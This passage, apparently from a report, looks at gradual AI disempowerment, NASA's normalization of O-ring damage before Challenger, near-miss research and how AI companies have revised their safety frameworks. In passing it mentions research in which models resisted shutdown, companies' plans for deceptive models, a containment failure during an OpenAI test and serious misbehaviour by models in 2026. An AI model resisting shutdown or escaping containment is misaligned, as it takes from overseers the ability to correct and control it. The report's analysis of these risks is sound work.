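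People could lose influence through the combined effect of AI systems even if each one does what its designers intended. The paper therefore argues that aligning individual systems isn't enough, and it says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Gradual progress is a poor defence against this danger because people have the most leverage at the start, when the harm is least visible, and there may never be a single event that forces a response.

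Oil-rich states offer some evidence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future government funded by AI to rentier states, which live on income from resources rather than their citizens' work. It urges governments to start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services. Their citizens do have little power over the government, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that resource wealth does less damage where strong institutions come first.

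Critics have questioned whether people would let gradual disempowerment continue. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge. It also disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI could give them more effective control over their situation. People might ask a trustworthy AI adviser where a proposed system of government would lead, and reject the system if it would disempower them. Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that companies and states, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI, so the best advice may go to organizations whose interests match ordinary people's less well than they appear to.

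Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds to scenarios in which feedback only makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, Jedlička argues, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. Beliefs can also change events, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt social break before any such AI exists.

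This is a good reason to doubt a smooth, unopposed decline, but a weaker one to expect better oversight, because conflict can produce bad laws or none, and Jedlička claims only that events could branch, reverse or jump. Protest works best while the protesters still have something to withhold, so an early backlash could achieve far more than the same backlash after AI has taken over most of the work.

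### How one ignored warning affects the next

The two sides can agree on how many warnings there will be and still disagree about their value. Suppose, for illustration, that a society gets five warnings about AI and each has a 30% chance of producing reform. If the warnings are independent, the chance that at least one leads to reform is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

Now suppose that each ignored warning halves the chance that the next one works. The five chances are then 30%, 15%, 7.5%, 3.75% and about 1.9%, and the chance that at least one warning produces reform is only 48%. Even an unlimited number of warnings would raise that to only about 49%.

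| Effect of an ignored warning | 1 warning | 5 warnings | 10 warnings | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the chance stays at 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | approaches 100% |
| Halves the next chance, from 30% | 30% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Halves the next chance, from 50% | 50% | 70% | 71% | 71% |

More time helps a lot if ignoring one warning doesn't make institutions less likely to act on the next, but it hardly helps if each ignored warning halves that likelihood. The 98% figure for ten failures in the argument for gradual progress rested on the first assumption.

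An ignored warning could weaken the next one in several ways. People may take a harmless outcome as reassurance, as managers did before the *Challenger* launch, because earlier shuttle flights had survived damage to the kind of seal that then failed. A business that survives one scandal may be larger and better connected by the next. Opponents of reform can also cite earlier warnings that were not followed by harm.

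An ignored warning can also make the next one more likely to produce reform. The campaigners in Parson's account came back with better evidence and cheaper remedies, and governments seem to have reacted faster to Omicron because they had practised on earlier variants. If each ignored warning added ten percentage points to the next one's chance, five warnings would produce reform 97% of the time. Ignored warnings could make real institutions both more and less responsive, for instance if specialists learned from each failure while voters lost interest. The outcome depends on which effect is larger among the people who have the power to act.

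### When gradual progress is safer

The table also shows the value of responding well early on. If each ignored warning halves the next one's chance of prompting a response, raising the first warning's chance from 30% to 50% lifts the long-run total from 49% to 71%. If the first warning's chance stays at 30%, going from five warnings to an unlimited number adds only about one percentage point.

Krakovna reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. She wrote that it isn't clear a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless more competent institutions are in place by the time general AI arrives. She hoped that rapid change might replace weak institutions with better ones, but she could also imagine the old ones failing before anyone had built replacements.

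This view risks becoming circular. If "competent" just means "able to handle AI", competent institutions would handle AI well by definition. Testing the claim requires naming the abilities in advance. For example, a government might need staff who can test a model without relying on its developer, and the legal power to stop a release. It would also need to have shown that it will use that power on a popular product.

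Having these abilities at the start may not be enough. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. If AI capabilities grow faster than institutions' ability to oversee them, the gap widens even when progress is smooth. They add that a widening gap can still leave a safe margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, so people can use the comparison to ask the right questions but not yet to measure how much danger they are in.

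Another version of the conditional view holds that gradual progress is safer on balance. Engineers who move in small steps are more likely to notice a fault before it causes a catastrophe. Outsiders also have longer to spot a dangerous project and stop it, whereas in a sudden leap the outcome could depend on one team's judgement.

Gradual progress has other disadvantages. More developers reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, so there are more chances for one of them to make a serious mistake. A careful developer has a smaller lead, which safety work may use up. The world may also change so much along the way that an agency designed for the first systems no longer fits the later ones. A long run without disaster is evidence that existing systems are fairly safe, but it also makes people who worry about the next system sound alarmist, even if that system differs from its predecessors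 in the ways that matter.

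## Whether organizations learn from near misses or come to accept them

The case for gradual progress depends on people treating early, survivable failures as warnings. NASA had many such failures before the *Challenger* disaster of January 1986. On at least half of the space shuttle's 24 earlier flights, hot gas burned or got past seals in the booster rockets. Engineers recovered nearly all the boosters, measured the damage and wrote it down. NASA kept flying the shuttle even though its engineers had years to act and the skill to understand the problem.

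### How NASA came to accept burnt seals

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel, built by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments (a field joint), and another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. The original standard was therefore that the rings should show no damage.

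Doubts about the joint began before the first flight. In a 1977 pressure test it opened, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected, and a 1979 memo called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable", but NASA still flew with the design.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan describes a five-step cycle that NASA repeated for years. A sign of danger appears, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle launches. At the next review, people compare any new damage with what they accepted last time.

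The tenth flight, in February 1984, went through all five steps. Inspectors found that gas had eroded one ring in a field joint by 0.040 inches and one in a nozzle joint by 0.039 inches. The rings were about 0.28 inches thick. Thiokol filed a problem report and raised the erosion at the flight readiness review, the series of meetings in which NASA decided whether to launch. Thiokol's engineers had calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held three times the motor's pressure. In late March, NASA's top-level review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The shuttle launched on 6 April and came back with 0.034 inches of erosion.

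After that, reviewers could compare new damage with a calculated maximum and a safe flight, and they no longer discussed the standard of no damage. The table gives the Presidential Commission's record of all 24 flights. "Blow-by" means that gas or soot got past the primary ring.

| Flight | Launch | Damage to field and nozzle joints | Response in later readiness reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apr 1981 | None | |
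| 2 | Nov 1981 | 0.053 in, field: the deepest in a field joint before the accident | No discussion at the next review |
| 3–5 | 1982 | None found; flight 4's boosters were lost at sea | |
| 6 | Apr 1983 | Heat on rings in both nozzle joints, no erosion | No discussion at the next review |
| 7–9 | 1983 | None | |
| 10 | Feb 1984 | 0.040 in, field; 0.039 in, nozzle | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 11 | Apr 1984 | 0.034 in, nozzle | Discussion at a lower level only |
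| 12 | Aug 1984 | 0.028 in, field; 0.046 in, nozzle; first blow-by | "Allowable" erosion |
| 13–14 | Oct–Nov 1984 | None | Reviewers noted the lack of damage |
| 15 | Jan 1985 | 0.038 in and 0.010 in, field; worst blow-by of any flight; heat on a backup ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 16 | Apr 1985 | 0.068 in, nozzle | No discussion |
| 17 | Apr 1985 | 0.171 in, nozzle; 0.032 in on the backup ring | Formal launch constraint, then a waiver for every later flight |
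| 18 | Jun 1985 | 0.023 in, nozzle; blow-by | No discussion |
| 19 | Jul 1985 | Heat on a nozzle ring, no erosion | Reviewers noted the lack of damage |
| 20 | Aug 1985 | 0.064 in, nozzle | "Within experience base" |
| 21 | Oct 1985 | None | Reviewers noted the lack of damage |
| 22 | Oct 1985 | 0.075 in, nozzle; blow-by in two field joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 | Nov 1985 | 0.039 in, nozzle; blow-by | "No 61-B flight anomalies" at the top level (61-B was this flight) |
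| 24 | Jan 1986 | 0.011 in, nozzle; 0.004 in, field; blow-by | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies", three days after launch (61-C was this flight) |

The damage didn't get steadily worse, which made the drift harder to notice. Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later chapter that compares *Challenger* with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, describes three kinds of misleading signals. Some were mixed, because a damaged flight was often followed by a clean one and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. For example, flight 15 followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By late 1985 the signals were also routine. Erosion was so common that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

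The damage on flight 17 should have ended this pattern. The primary O-ring had eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum and had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it wouldn't recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last flight.

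Before each launch, technicians checked the rings by pumping air into the joint. Mulloy explained that on flight 17 the pressure had been too low to blow through the putty, so the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. NASA doubled the pressure. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that the calculated maximum had just proved wrong for a nozzle joint, so the similar calculation for field joints was suspect too.

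The new pressure also made damage more likely, because air from the leak check made holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas through. As NASA raised the nozzle check from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about this effect and accepted it because they wanted to be certain that the rings had passed the check.

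Mulloy told the commission that the margin was wide. A ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, and the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches, less than half that. But earlier reviews had compared a possible erosion of 0.090 inches with a tested limit of 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%. The margin looked wide only when he compared the limit with the worst erosion so far, rather than with the erosion NASA's own analysis had shown was possible.

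Some of the people closest to the seals drew the opposite conclusion from the same flights. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that if the problem in flight 17's nozzle joint occurred in a field joint, the joint could as easily fail as hold, and that people would die if it failed. Thiokol set up a task force in August and listed 43 possible designs for the field joint. In October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the task force's delays with the word "HELP!" Thiokol was learning in the sense that some of its staff understood the danger and were working on a repair. But its August briefing to NASA headquarters, which recommended faster work on the seals, also concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

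That December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time, and Thiokol proposed closing this one before it had a fix. When the commission's chairman asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before *Challenger* launched. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake.

The commission mostly blamed managers' decisions and poor communication. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, saying NASA lowered its standards a little "because we got away with it last time". Vaughan disagrees about the cause. She argues that managers followed the rules and were confident partly because they had done so. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own analysis, so each conclusion that the seals were safe became the basis for the next.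 She calls this structural secrecy, because the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was even though nobody was concealing it.

Vaughan exaggerates slightly when she writes that everyone at NASA knew about the seals. The chief of the astronaut office referred to "the secret seal", and a former head of the agency told the commission that he had no specific concerns about the joint. Thiokol's analysis after flight 15 fits her broader point better. It filled 18 pages at one level of review and mentioned the cold, but by the top level it had shrunk to a one-page chart that left out the cold.

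### What 24 successful flights prove

A run of safe flights is evidence of safety, but people tend to overestimate how much. Suppose that every flight has the same independent chance *p* of disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run that good would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The shuttle's first 24 successful flights rule out, at the usual standard of confidence, only risks above about 12% per flight. The risk could have been much lower. A shuttle that failed once in 1,000 flights would have had a 98% chance of surviving the first 24, and one that failed once in 100 would have had a 79% chance, so the flight record is only weak evidence for one of these risks over the other.

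One more success also reduces the bound only slightly. The 24th flight lowered it from 12.2% to 11.7%. Reaching 1% would have taken a total of 299 flights without a disaster.

Even the 12% upper bound is optimistic, because it is calculated as if all 24 flights had tested the same system. NASA introduced a lighter booster case on flight 6 and a new putty on flight 8, and it raised the leak-check pressure several times. Only eight flights used the highest pressure on both kinds of joint, and the upper bound for those eight alone is 31%.

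Engineers also had evidence from the Air Force's Titan rocket, which had a similar joint. George Morefield, an engineer at another contractor, told Mulloy in 1984 that Titan had flown more than a thousand joints without a failure. By the same arithmetic, the risk for a Titan joint would be below about 0.3%. But Morefield mentioned Titan as part of a warning that he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

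The weather also differed between flights. On *Challenger*'s last launch the joint was at about 31°F, and the coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F. Without knowing how temperature affected the rings, nobody could infer much about a launch that cold from warmer ones, however many there had been.

Comparing the damaged flights with the undamaged ones would have provided useful information about temperature. The night before the launch, managers looked only at flights with damage, which had happened at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights. Field joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%. The commission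 picked out temperature after the accident, so that figure somewhat overstates the evidence. But Thiokol had also tested the rings directly by June 1985. At 100°F a ring kept its seal as the metal moved away, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

The same limits apply to AI. People use a popular model millions of times a day, so its developer can measure common failures precisely. But a long safe record with weaker models is limited evidence about how stronger ones will behave, just as the record of warm launches was limited evidence about a cold one.

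### Near misses that feel like successes

NASA's launch schedule and tight budget could by themselves explain its choices, but experiments suggest that people misread near misses even without such pressure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower only after a failure.

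In the second part of the research, people made risky choices themselves, in tasks such as operating a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures and added a paragraph about near misses for one group. The near-miss information led people to choose the riskier option.

Participants didn't necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure, but they felt safer about the same probability. Their reaction therefore may not be explained by sensible updating, in which people lower the estimated risk a little when a danger repeatedly fails to cause harm. Better statistics may not prevent this complacency, since a manager could accept that the data allow a 12% risk and still feel comfortable.

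These experiments tested individuals who faced no real danger and had no safety department to consult. They are good evidence about how a near miss feels, but weaker evidence about what an airline or regulator will do after one. But the NASA participants make it harder to dismiss the result as a beginner's mistake.

How a near miss is described also affects how careful people are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked why people are so often unprepared for familiar hazards such as hurricanes. In their research, the same sort of event can look like proof of resilience (the storm came and the house survived) or of vulnerability (the tree missed the house by a metre). According to a summary by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, near misses that suggest resilience substantially reduce the precautions people take. People who hear about near misses that suggest vulnerability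 are about as careful as people who have heard of no near miss.

This is discouraging for gradualists because it suggests that an ordinary near miss tends to make people less careful, and that a good explanation of the danger may only cancel that effect. Sandman makes an exception for very vivid and frightening events, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

### Rockets, airlines and drug companies

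Studies of whole industries are more hopeful, with some conditions. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organizations around the world that launch rockets into orbit, and compared how well each organization's past successes and failures predicted its later performance. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot those lessons more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure. A launch failure is an unusually clear lesson because the loss of a rocket is obvious.

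In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines had fewer accidents following earlier accidents and near misses. Their statistical model compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines wouldn't distort the result. Airlines improved after accidents, including those at other companies, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses that carried no clear sign of serious danger.

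The airline result is the best evidence here for the gradualist side, because the organizations were real and the events were not disasters. It conflicts somewhat with the experiments, in which even an alarming near miss did no better than none. One likely reason is that participants in the experiments only read about an event, whereas airline staff must report incidents and outside investigators may examine the serious ones. The study shows that airlines learned from obvious near misses, but it doesn't separate the effect of investigation from the effect of fright.

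Organizations can also forget what they have learned. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) and found that they alternated between focusing on safety after a serious error and drifting back to other goals as time passed without another. By this account, a company may be most careless after its precautions have worked for a long time.

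### When a warning leads to lasting change

The clearest condition for learning in these studies is that people can see the danger. NASA fits this too. Vaughan notes that the agency always halted flights to fix problems that plainly threatened to destroy the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The same managers, under the same schedule, behaved differently depending on how obvious the threat was, which is hard to explain if they simply didn't care about safety.

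Severity helps for a similar reason, but it isn't enough. The worst O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident led to a launch constraint, a task force and a briefing at NASA headquarters, but the shuttle kept flying. The deepest erosion in a field joint occurred on the shuttle's second flight, when a pause would have been least disruptive, and nobody raised it at the next review.

An independent investigator can reveal a danger that isn't obvious. Before *Challenger*, NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority and couldn't run their own tests to dispute an engineer's assessment. An outside panel was more independent but inspected infrequently. Barkett and colleagues recommend two aviation models for AI. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of both the industry and its regulator and publishes its findings in full.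 The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes anonymous reports without assigning blame, so a pilot can describe a frightening mistake that no one else saw.

How much people report also depends on their managers. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* (2023) describes earlier research in which management's commitment to safety could raise the number of reported incidents while the actual number fell. A company that punishes managers when reports rise will probably get fewer reports and learn less.

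NASA's second shuttle disaster, the loss of *Columbia*, shows that the lessons of an accident can fade if nothing protects them. After *Challenger*, the agency reviewed its full list of critical parts, began tracking all anomalies over time, let engineers attend every level of the readiness review and had astronauts sign the final approval. It also created a safety office at headquarters. The commission that investigated *Challenger* wanted this office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA let each space centre keep its own safety staff, funded by the activities they were supposed to check.

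When money became tight, NASA cut safety staff again and gave more of the work to contractors, while the construction of the International Space Station added a new schedule to meet. A run of 87 safe missions made the cuts look reasonable. If nothing had changed between flights, that record would put the 95% upper bound on the chance of losing a shuttle at about 3.4% per flight. Pieces of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on many of those missions, and engineers had come to treat this as normal. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing at launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Days afterwards the programme manager held up a similar piece and said that "we were comfortable with it."

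Vaughan found that many people at NASA saw no parallel with *Challenger* because the agency had changed so much. The reforms had become a reason for confidence. She attributes much of the relapse to the White House and Congress, which set NASA's goals and budget. If she is right, an organization can learn a lesson properly and still lose it because of decisions outsiders make.

### The problem of hindsight

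Nearly everything people know about the normalization of deviance comes from organizations that had disasters. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* (2024), on safety in healthcare, says it seems universally true that people identify early warning signs after a major accident. Tinsley writes that many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses. Both statements describe what came before disasters, so neither gives the chance that an organization with warning signs will later have one.

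Drift can be behind most disasters even if it rarely leads to one. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 organizations drift away from their safety standards and 2% of those have a disaster, while 0.5% of the other 600 do. That makes eight disasters among the organizations that drifted and three among the rest. Investigators would find drift behind 73% of the disasters, even though 98% of the organizations that drifted never had one. If they studied only the disasters, they could easily overestimate how often drift leads to one. Drift would still be worth preventing because it quadruples the risk, but it would be a poor way to predict which organization will fail.

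Cases in which an organization noticed the problem and corrected it are undercounted, because a successful repair doesn't prompt a presidential commission. Vaughan makes the related point that the loss of *Columbia* draws attention to what NASA's reforms after *Challenger* failed to prevent, while the mistakes they did prevent leave little trace. Researchers have also studied "high-reliability organizations", which run dangerous operations for long periods with very few accidents. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* (2025) describes near misses as a source of early warnings for such organizations that comes with little or no harm.

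Some departures from a standard are justified. Engineers set many limits before they have much experience, so a limit may turn out to be stricter than necessary. Every space shuttle mission had anomalies in many parts. If NASA had grounded the shuttle until every part behaved exactly as predicted, it might never have flown.

Barkett and colleagues accept part of this objection. They chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues, which covered 33 studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail and found evidence of these dynamics in all five industries. This makes it unlikely that NASA was unusual. But the review collected studies that had applied the idea of normalization,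 so it doesn't show how common normalization is among organizations in general.

The objection is weaker against the airline and rocket studies, which counted uneventful periods as well as failures, and it doesn't apply to the experiments, where researchers assigned the near misses. These studies support the claim that people readily discount a near miss when its danger isn't obvious, but that organizations do learn from near misses when the danger is obvious. This is a narrower claim than the famous disasters seem to support.

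The danger to *Challenger* was also partly visible before the accident. Marshall's engineers objected to the booster joint before the shuttle had flown, and Boisjoly warned of such an accident six months before it happened. A reviewer in 1985 could have told whether confidence was justified or standards had slipped by asking whether anyone understood why the O-rings were eroding and whether NASA's original standard would have allowed the damage. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed, and the original standard allowed no erosion.

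## What AI companies have done with warnings and with their own rules

Reviewers could compare every flight with NASA's original standard for the O-rings. AI companies had no similar standard until 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework. Companies have since revised their frameworks repeatedly, and in 2026 several had to respond to serious misbehaviour by their own models. These revisions and responses help to show whether frontier developers learn from small failures or get used to them.

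### Four conditions of past disasters

Barkett and colleagues argue that four organizational conditions preceded the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, and that AI companies now have all four.

Production pressure makes safety work feel like an obstacle. At NASA, engineers who wanted to delay a launch ended up having to prove it was unsafe, when those who wanted to launch should have had to prove it was safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same reversal in AI, where a few companies compete with each other and the United States competes with China.

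False assurance from prior success is the mistake of treating a lack of disasters as proof of safety. A developer makes this mistake when it tests a model, sells it, sees no catastrophe, and then trusts both the model and the tests more than that record justifies.

Structural secrecy, which Vaughan found at NASA, can also arise at AI companies. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work apart and have different incentives, so a worrying test result may never influence the person who decides on a release.

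Independent oversight also erodes. Boeing and its regulator grew too close over decades, but outsiders who want to check AI companies have depended on those companies from the start, because people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them. Barkett and colleagues expect the gap between what developers can assess and what outsiders can assess to widen every year.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Competition and self-written rules are easy to document, but structural secrecy is hard to observe from outside, and the paper relies on public complaints by safety researchers who had left their companies. For false assurance, it cites OpenAI's security incident of July 2026. But that incident happened during a test, so it shows a failure of containment rather than complacency after years of trouble-free use. The decisions OpenAI's staff made in the weeks before it are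 more relevant.

Barkett and colleagues also admit that their analogy has limits. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away, but often nobody can say whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly or normal. AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They employ large safety teams, and some publicize the dangers themselves. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness doesn't prevent normalization if the organization stays the same, but they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

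Awareness may matter more than that reply allows. In Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, managers approved the launch because they saw no violation. A company that describes a danger in public and then relaxes a rule because its rivals won't follow it is closer to the older picture of managers who weigh risks against benefits. Independent reviewers can help people who don't notice that their standards have slipped, but people who notice and think they can't stop alone need rules that also bind their competitors.

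### Testing the revisions

Barkett and colleagues propose using the history of the safety frameworks to distinguish learning from normalization. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and refine or strengthen the thresholds at which companies require more safeguards. If normalization is occurring, revisions should follow competitive events, make the language more permissive, and further entrench clauses about matching competitors.

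The timing of a revision is, on its own, weak evidence of why a company made it. Suppose rivals release important models at random, once every three weeks on average. The chance that at least one release fell in the 30 days before any given date is then 1 − e^(−30/21), or about 76%. Most revisions would therefore come within 30 days after a rival's release even if companies ignored their rivals. Safety findings are frequent too, so the direction of a change and the reason for it deserve more weight than its date.

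Barkett and colleagues left the test to future researchers. The verdicts in the last column of the table below are this report's first attempt at it. "Evidence" means a change mainly followed new safety information. "Competition" means it responded to rivals or prepared for what they might do. "About to bind" means the company changed a rule shortly before the rule could have restricted it. The table covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and, up to September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Anthropic entries come mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

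| Revision | What changed | Company's reason | What was happening | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Tighter: a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Looser: six months between full tests instead of three; a wider exception for when rivals take fewer precautions | Frequent deadlines made for worse tests | Anthropic had found small breaches of its own rules | Mostly evidence; competition for the exception |
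| Feb 2025, Google DeepMind 2 | Tighter: recommended security levels; a plan for deceptive models. Looser: adoption may depend on other developers | Security helps less if only one developer has it | The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model in January | Evidence and competition |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Tighter: a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. Looser: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels | Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February | Probably evidence |
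| Apr 2025, OpenAI 2 | Tighter: reports on safeguards. Looser: persuasion no longer a tracked risk; requirements may fall if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards | Other policies cover persuasion; rivals may change the overall risk | OpenAI released its o3 model the next day | Competition |
| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | Looser: the security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the risk hardly changes | Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later | About to bind |
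| Sep 2025, Google DeepMind 3 | Tighter: a threshold for harmful manipulation; measures for models that might resist shutdown | New research on these risks | Researchers had published experiments in which models resisted shutdown | Evidence |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | Tighter: regular risk reports and public safety goals. Looser: no commitment to pause; a higher threshold for AI research | One company can't keep the risk low alone | Anthropic had said two weeks earlier that it was getting harder to rule out the old threshold | Competition; about to bind |
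| Apr–May 2026, Anthropic 3.1–3.3 | Tighter: an oversight trust can request outside review. Also clearer thresholds | Readers had found some wording unclear | Anthropic had published its first risk report | Evidence |
| Jul 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | Tighter: Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report. Looser: at least 200 employees see the full text, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some details are too sensitive to share so widely | The company was growing | Neither |
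| Aug 2026, OpenAI starts a rewrite | Direction unclear | A model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks | The July security incident | Evidence; about to bind |

New evidence at least partly explains six of the ten rows, which counts against reading them as a simple decline. In its account of the October 2024 revision, Anthropic (2026) lists its own lapses during the policy's first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance, and it doubled the time allowed between rounds of tests. Testing less often but more thoroughly may well catch more, though a less charitable reading is that Anthropic relaxed a deadline it had missed.

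The best evidence for normalization in the table is the spread of clauses about competitors. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, point out that the second version of the policy broadened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic's changelog didn't list this among the most notable changes. Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted clauses about other developers in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic turned several of its stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

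A single company can defend each clause, since a developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But if every developer adopts a burdensome safeguard only after the others have, none has a reason to go first.

Companies may also examine a rule closely only when they are about to apply it, so both honest and convenient corrections would tend to come at that point. But honest corrections should sometimes make a rule stricter. Anthropic's May 2025 change made a security standard easier to meet, and its February 2026 rewrite raised a threshold that its models were approaching. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but OpenAI's rewrite will add a third. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began the rewrite after its Astra model neared a critical threshold. Whether OpenAI strengthens that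 limit or moves it will be more informative than the fact that it responded.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's revisions fairly easily because the company keeps a changelog. It has also published marked-up comparisons for four of its smaller revisions, but its list of versions doesn't include one for the February 2026 rewrite, where readers would need it most.

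Before that rewrite, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have reached 54%.

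Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions to the frameworks had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification, though they don't call this deliberate. Where a company publishes neither a changelog nor its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat, and they have little evidence with which to apply the test that Barkett and colleagues propose.

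The paper acknowledges that low scores are partly natural in a young field, but the field's youth explains some of them better than others. Companies trailed their best peers most on governance, where the median score was 20% and the best available practice would have earned 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks and airlines already know how to do both, so AI companies don't need a scientific advance to start.

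Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A stated limit would make it obvious when a company later relaxed its standards. NASA's reviewers had such a limit and stopped referring to it. Most AI companies have never set one, which makes them more vulnerable to a shifting baseline than to normalization of deviance in the strict sense.

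These scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, not what they do. A company may take precautions it never promised, or ignore promises that earned it points. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and their scoring involved judgement.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework matters most because the framework had scored highest and many other companies had modelled theirs on it. Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a set of capability levels with matching safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

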